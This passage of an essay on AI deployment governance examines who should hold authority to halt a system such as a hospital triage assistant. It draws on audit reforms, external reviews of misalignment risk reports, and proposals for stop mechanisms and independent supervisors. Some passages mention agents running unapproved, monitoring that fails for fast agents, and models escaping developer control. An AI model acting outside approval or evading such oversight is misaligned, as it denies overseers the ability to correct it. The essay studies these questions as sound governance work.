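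Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked plants under the old system. For particulates, a common air pollutant, auditors had reported only 7% of readings over the legal limit, while the rechecks found 59%. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with only 19% in the rechecks.

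Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 of every 100 readings, across all pollutants, as within the limit. The new system reduced that to about five. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants it audited under the new system, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors replacing worse ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the trial, reports a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few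 extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters. Honest reports probably changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to punish them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

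The trial tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. But the pollution levels auditors reported jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor with a higher fee but no rechecks could keep the money and skip the measurements, and one who faced rechecks but still needed the factory's business would have a reason to stay lenient. The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

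In 2015, Gujarat began using software to assign auditors to factories at random across the state, so that neither the regulator nor the auditors could choose who inspected whom. The evaluation body 3ie, which funded the study, notes that conditions were unusually favourable. Factories, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the old system was failing, and the regulator had helped to design the trial. India's national audit rules took effect on 29 August 2025, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* explains that they also provide for random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear authority and poor transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

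The American rule for rigs (eCFR) keeps part of the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, since operators arrange their own audits. An accredited outside firm must audit each operator's safety system every three years, and the lead auditor must have no affiliation with the operator. But the rest of the audit team can include the operator's own staff.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The evidence from the water crews suggests that a hospital should have a fallback ready before it switches on a triage assistant. If enough trained nurses are on duty to rank patients themselves, turning the assistant off for a night is an ordinary staffing decision. But patients will wait longer without the assistant if the hospital has already cut those posts, and staff will hesitate to turn it off for the same reason as a repair crew with no replacement.

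The offshore rule and the shuttle waivers suggest that restarting needs as much care as stopping. One named person should have to give written reasons for switching the assistant back on, and the people who raised the problem should be able to see them. This advice is based on how the rules work and what went wrong in particular accidents, which is weaker evidence than a trial. The Gujarat results are stronger evidence, and they support paying testers from a source that doesn't depend on the launch, repeating some of their tests, and making sure that somebody acts on bad results.

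AI lacks some of the features that help these rules work. A rig worker can often see or smell a gas leak, but counting the emergencies an AI system misses takes time. A network with 1,000 emergencies a year in the badly served group would collect the 59 cases needed for a convincing pilot in about three weeks, while a small hospital with 50 a year would need more than a year. By contrast, Gujarat's engineering colleges could recheck a factory within days.

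Restarting an AI system can also take much longer than restarting an assembly line. After a fault, the integrator may have to change the model and run another pilot, so a false alarm could cause weeks of delay. Giving every employee a veto over the whole system would then be very disruptive. It would be less disruptive to let a nurse stop the assistant for one patient or one department while somebody else checks the figures.

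The auditors in Gujarat had legal limits to measure against, and the Artemis engineers had their 4%, but triage software has no agreed limit. A hospital can set its own limit before the pilot, but the managers who set it can also relax it when the result is disappointing. If the limit is a firm 5% and the integrator pays the testers, they will be tempted to report passing results, and the hospital should expect a lot of results just under 5%.

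## Where should the authority to stop an AI deployment sit?

A hospital's limit on missed emergencies protects patients only if someone can stop the triage assistant when it exceeds that limit. Some researchers and lawmakers would rely on the company that trained the model to stop it. Others prefer the integrator, the buyer or an outside supervisor, or want several of them to have the power to stop a system on their own.

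### What makes a good holder?

Whoever has the authority to stop a deployment should know about the hazard and be able to halt the system without anyone's consent. They should lose little by stopping it, and their income should not depend on the sale. They should also be able to pay for the harm if they wrongly let the system run. Nobody should be able to get around their refusal by finding someone else to approve the deployment.

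Four possible holders compare as follows in the triage case:

| Test | Model provider | Integrator | Officer at the buyer | Outside supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the hazard | Faults in the model, but not results in the wards | Its own tests, and ward results if the hospital shares them | Pilot and daily results | Only what others disclose or it can inspect |
| Can halt the system | Yes, if it hosts the model | Before delivery, or later if it hosts the assistant | Yes, at the network's own sites | Only if a law or contract says so |
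| Can stop cheaply | One customer's fees matter little, but a cut-off may affect others | No, if it is paid at go-live | Yes, if nurses can take over | Yes, though it may act slowly |
| Independent of the sale | No | No | Partly, because the employer wants the savings | Yes, if neither side of the sale pays it |
| Can pay for a mistake | Usually | Often not | The network can; the officer can't | Seldom has to |
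| Hard to replace | For a while | Late in a project | Yes | Yes, within its jurisdiction |

None of them passes every test, but some weaknesses are easier to fix than others. A contract can make the integrator share its test results, and a hospital can stop tying its safety officer's bonus to the launch. Making a consultant irreplaceable is much harder. It therefore makes sense to start with whoever can stop the system and cannot be bypassed, then supply the information and independence they lack.

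*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the power to act. It defines control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene in time to change the outcome. It calls for a named owner for every consequential decision, a stop mechanism that somebody has used or tested, and an independent supervisor with the power to halt certain actions. A company that has never stopped anything should disclose this.

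The paper is a proposal, supported mainly by a list of fifty older arrangements, from football referees to quarantine. The researchers acknowledge that neither these analogies nor the theories they cite prove that the measures would work for AI. Three of the researchers also develop tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

### The model provider

A model provider can correct a fault for all its customers at once. If the model garbles drug names, each hospital using it would otherwise have to discover the problem separately. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) make a related argument in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* about companies that modify other companies' models. They note that providers are generally well resourced, and they expect that governments will need some rules requiring providers to build in safeguards or restrict what customers may change.

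The main objection is that private companies would govern their customers' affairs. A provider that could veto a hospital's triage policy would be making medical decisions about patients it never sees, and a few large providers might make such decisions for thousands of hospitals. A practical difficulty, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge, is that providers cannot predict the risks of every modification and may respond to new duties by restricting useful ones.

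Customers also can't be sure that a provider will keep its promises to stop. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts an argument between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. Calvin complained that the latest version of Anthropic's main safety policy had abandoned commitments to slow down or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about risk, regardless of what its competitors did. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed safety decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering requests related to biological weapons. Those decisions are evidence that a provider will sometimes refuse at its own expense, but outsiders can't rely much on a commitment that the company can rewrite.

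A narrower power would answer much of the objection about private government. The provider could suspend its model only because of a serious fault in the model, or because a customer was breaking the law or terms published in advance. It would have to give reasons and hear appeals. If it learned that the triage assistant was missing emergencies for some other reason, it would have to tell the hospital, which would decide what to do. Published terms could still forbid lawful uses, as Anthropic's did for the Pentagon, but customers would know about them before building anything.

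### The integrator

The integrator is the first company to have the finished assistant, so it can test how the model behaves with the hospital's data and the integrator's own instructions, which the provider could not do. This is the best argument for professional sign-off, whether by a licensed AI builder, as Sharma proposes, or by someone who already has a licence, such as a doctor.

But the integrator is usually waiting for its go-live payment, and a small integrator may be unable to compensate many patients. Integrators would also be hard to supervise. Williams and colleagues note that the companies and individuals who modify models are numerous and spread around the world, and may not know enough about the original model to find its faults. Uniform rules could burden thousands of harmless projects.

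The paper compares three policies: directly regulating firms that modify AI models, regulating the providers of those models, or adding no new rules and relying on voluntary guidance and a clearer account of how tort law applies. It recommends guidance now and, when governments regulate model providers, some duties for those providers to reduce the risks from modifications. Governments would then directly regulate only the modifying firms that could still raise risk to an unacceptable level, and might require them to test their modified models for new dangers and report incidents.

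That order makes sense for the risks that most concern them, such as a change that makes a model willing to help with chemical weapons, because a provider may be able to prevent such a modification. It works less well for triage, where the fault may appear only after the integrator combines a sound model with a particular hospital's records.

Sign-off is still useful if the signer vouches only for the tests. The assistant could not go live without the signature, and the hospital could still refuse to deploy it even with one.

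### A named officer at the buyer

The final decision could rest with a named person at the hospital, since nobody can bypass the hospital's refusal in its own wards. Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility along the supply chain according to how much each party contributes to the risk, what it knows, what it controls and how able it is to prevent harm, but would keep the regulated organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible. They point out that British financial regulation already makes individual managers answerable for risks in their area. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly want each hospital or bank to name someone who can overrule an AI system, and to count how often that happens.

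Reed and colleagues' four factors are more useful for dividing duties than for deciding who has the final say. A court might assign 20% of the responsibility to the provider, 30% to the integrator and 50% to the hospital, and divide the damages that way. But the assistant is either on or off, so one person needs to be able to decide whether to stop it before anyone is hurt.

The officer works for an organisation that wants the savings, and could be pressured as Boeing's in-house inspectors were. Reporting to the board instead of the project's sponsor would help, as would a salary that doesn't depend on the launch. The officer could also become too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that people who face too much personal blame choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. A safety officer who is blamed for missed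 emergencies but not for long queues would have the same incentive to refuse. The researchers suggest judging whether the officer considered the evidence and answered warnings in writing, instead of only how the decision turned out.

Another objection applies to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) argues that monitoring and enforcement might not work for agents that act very quickly and make decisions nobody can interpret. A nurse can intervene when the triage assistant ranks a patient too low, but an agent paying invoices could make thousands of mistakes before the officer reads about the first.

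For such systems, the officer would have to set limits in advance that halt the agent automatically, much as stock exchanges suspend trading when prices fall too far. Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose a register that gives each agent a named owner, a stated purpose, no more access than it needs and an expiry date, so that an agent everyone has forgotten stops running. In a survey they cite, 82% of organisations found agents running that nobody had approved, though they describe the survey as rough because a seller of control tools commissioned it. These measures only partly answer Kolt, because an automatic limit catches only the problems that somebody thought to measure.

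### An outside supervisor

Rosenbacke and colleagues want each leading AI laboratory to have an independent internal team, funded from a pool that all the laboratories pay into. The team could block training runs above a certain size, the release of models above a certain capability level, or the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. The person holding this power would not report to the chief executive. The arrangement could begin as a contract that takes effect once enough laboratories have signed, but the researchers think it would eventually need a law, because a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw from a contract.

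Current outside checks are much weaker. In October 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed the section on misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither, but METR had no power to halt anything.

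METR's access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was receiving access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a veto.

Anthropic can still withhold evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could speed up other AI developers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that July's models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR could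 not require the company to act on that view.

Publication can still change what a company writes. After reviewing an earlier risk report, METR (2026) said in May that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's stated criteria rule out evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially. But Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, also helps clients use Claude and so has a commercial interest in the model's success.

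An outside supervisor could also fail to use its powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the Swiss financial regulator, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. They therefore propose recording a supervisor's decisions not to act as well as its decisions to stop a deployment.

Supervisors also need something to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to expect outsiders to verify a company's claims about whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, because there are no settled methods for finding out. She wants the evidence to be more open. Triage software is easier to assess because staff can count missed emergencies, but no supervisor could examine every hospital's software in as much detail as METR examined one company's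 models.

### Should the government have to ask a court?

In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that under the draft the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger. The danger would have to involve more than $1 billion of damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model.

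Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. The company could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act, a rival bipartisan bill, provides for standards and licensing. The court would not have to defer to the evaluators or the department. It would have to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, users and the public, but Calvin points out that the draft does not require it to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

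*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes Anthropic as on the defensive over its draft bill. The company has since promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. Hashim praises the draft's provisions on security and on models that escape containment.

There is a good argument for involving a judge. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how much damage officials can do to a company they dislike, and a court can stop them from using safety as a pretext. But if a danger is imminent, the public needs protection while the court considers the evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, with a fast right of appeal, which would give the company its hearing soon after the stop instead of before it.

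The bill would not help the triage patients, because the assistant's errors come from none of the three listed dangers.

### What happens when everyone has a veto?

When several parties can independently stop a deployment, they can make up for one another's weaknesses. The provider may know about a fault that the hospital cannot see, and if an officer gives in to pressure, the integrator can still refuse. Rosenbacke and colleagues favour this kind of arrangement, in which laboratories, governments, investors and the organisations using AI each exercise their own power.

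However, extra checks can make people less careful. Suppose one careful reviewer catches 90% of dangerous systems and wrongly blocks 5% of safe ones. If three equally careful reviewers each have a veto and make mistakes independently, they catch 99.9% of dangerous systems but wrongly block 1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup> = 14% of safe ones. If each reviewer instead relies on the others and catches only half of the dangerous systems, together they catch 1 − 0.5<sup>3</sup> = 87.5%, which is less than the single careful reviewer catches. If each still wrongly blocks 5% of safe systems, the hospital also loses 14% of them instead of 5%.

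When the holders share one broad question, such as "is it safe?", they can also blame each other more easily. In the Hyatt case, the engineers and the steel company each thought the other had designed the connection. The holders should answer separate questions. The provider could vouch for the model version and disclose its known faults, the integrator could vouch for tests of the finished assistant, and the hospital's officer could decide whether the results were good enough for its patients. If the integrator skipped its tests, it could not claim that they were the provider's responsibility.

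A provider also needs stronger evidence to suspend a model everywhere than a nurse needs to turn the assistant off for one shift. Even if the model is faulty, many hospitals could lose a service that works well for them.

Counting stops is a poor way to judge the arrangement, because a high number may mean either that reviewers are alert or that the integrator keeps delivering bad software. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to count how many decisions changed after a challenge, since a good challenge often makes a stop unnecessary.

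### Who has to prove what, and who may restart?

How sure someone should be that a system is dangerous before stopping it depends on the harm of running a dangerous system and the benefit lost by stopping a safe one. Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous, *H* the net harm from a week's use if it is, and *B* the benefit of a week's use if it isn't. Stopping for the week is better if *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently if *p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*).

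If *H* is nine times *B*, the hospital should stop once the probability of danger exceeds 10%, without waiting for proof or even until danger is more likely than not. If the hospital has dismissed the nurses who could replace the assistant, *B* is larger because patients would wait much longer without it. If *B* rises from 1 to 6 while *H* stays at 9, the threshold rises to 40%. Keeping enough nurses therefore lets the hospital act on weaker evidence.

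The same reasoning favours requiring the integrator to show that the assistant is safe before go-live, when nurses are still doing the work and a delay usually does little harm. The case is weaker for a tool that would replace something much worse. A hospital with no specialist at night might reasonably accept less evidence before switching on a scan-reading tool than it would if a specialist were available.

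The rule for restarting can reverse the burden of proof without anyone noticing. If a stop lapses after 48 hours, the person who ordered it has to prove the danger by then, whereas a stop that lasts until someone produces evidence of safety puts the burden on those who want to resume. A time limit makes sense when a provider or supervisor suspends a service for many organisations, because a mistake would affect all of them and they had no part in the decision. A stop in the hospital's own wards should last until the fault is resolved.

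The safety officer should decide whether to restart the assistant, not the executive who promised the savings, and the person who raised the problem should be able to appeal to the board. This is a better compromise than requiring the consent of whoever stopped the assistant, as the airline rule in effect does for captains and dispatchers, because that would give any one employee a permanent veto.

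### How this could work for the triage assistant

The arrangement below is an illustration. No regulator or professional body has adopted it, and a real hospital would need to choose its own limits.

| Party | Trigger | Person | Contract clause | Payment change | Restart rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | A serious fault in the model or a planned change to it | A named safety manager | Disclose known medical faults; give notice of changes and keep the tested version available during retesting | No minimum usage fees during a suspension | Can restore the model, but not restart the assistant |
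| Integrator | A failed test, or no test of the current version | The engineer or clinician who signs the test results | No delivery without a signature; no penalty for a delay backed by evidence | Half the go-live fee for complete results, good or bad; half after six months within the limit | Must fix the fault and repeat the test |
| Consultant | Bad or missing results for any patient group | The partner in charge | Send a finished report directly to the hospital's safety officer | A fixed fee, and no later work that depends on the launch | Has no vote |
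| Hospital network | A failed pilot, or too many missed emergencies later | A clinical safety officer who reports to the board | Can suspend at once without penalty | The officer's pay doesn't depend on the launch; the budget keeps enough nurses | The officer decides, with written reasons |

The officer makes the final decision because the network can stop the assistant without affecting anyone else's patients. The integrator must also sign off before deployment, but its signature alone is not enough. The consultant can withhold its recommendation but has no veto, since the network could hire another firm.

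Suppose the network sets its limit at a 5% miss rate in every group. A pilot with 59 emergencies and no misses would give 95% confidence that the assistant met the limit, but an assistant as good as the nurses, with a true miss rate of 2%, would pass only 30% of the time. A pilot with 181 emergencies and up to four misses allowed would give the same confidence, and the same assistant would pass 70% of the time. The network would need about nine weeks to collect that many cases from the badly served group. Nurses would make all the decisions during the pilot, so the extra weeks would not expose patients to the assistant's errors.

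Once the assistant is in use, staff could check the later diagnoses of patients it ranked and divide each group's emergencies into blocks of 60. A fifth miss within a block would trigger a suspension. At a true miss rate of 2%, this would cause a needless suspension in the badly served group about once every eight or nine years. At 20%, the fifth miss would come after an average of 25 emergencies, or about nine days, plus the time needed to confirm the diagnoses. Smaller faults would take longer to find. At 5%, each block would have only an 18% chance of triggering a suspension.

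Any nurse could ignore the assistant's ranking, or switch the assistant off in her department for the rest of her shift, without waiting for the fifth miss. The officer would have a day to decide whether to suspend it across the network. If the officer refused, the nurse could take the matter to the board's patient-safety committee and then to a regulator.

A small hospital with 50 such emergencies a year would need more than three and a half years to complete the same pilot. It could instead combine its results with those of similar hospitals using the same version of the assistant. An outside supervisor would be well placed to organise this and set a common limit. Each hospital's officer would keep the power to switch the assistant off.
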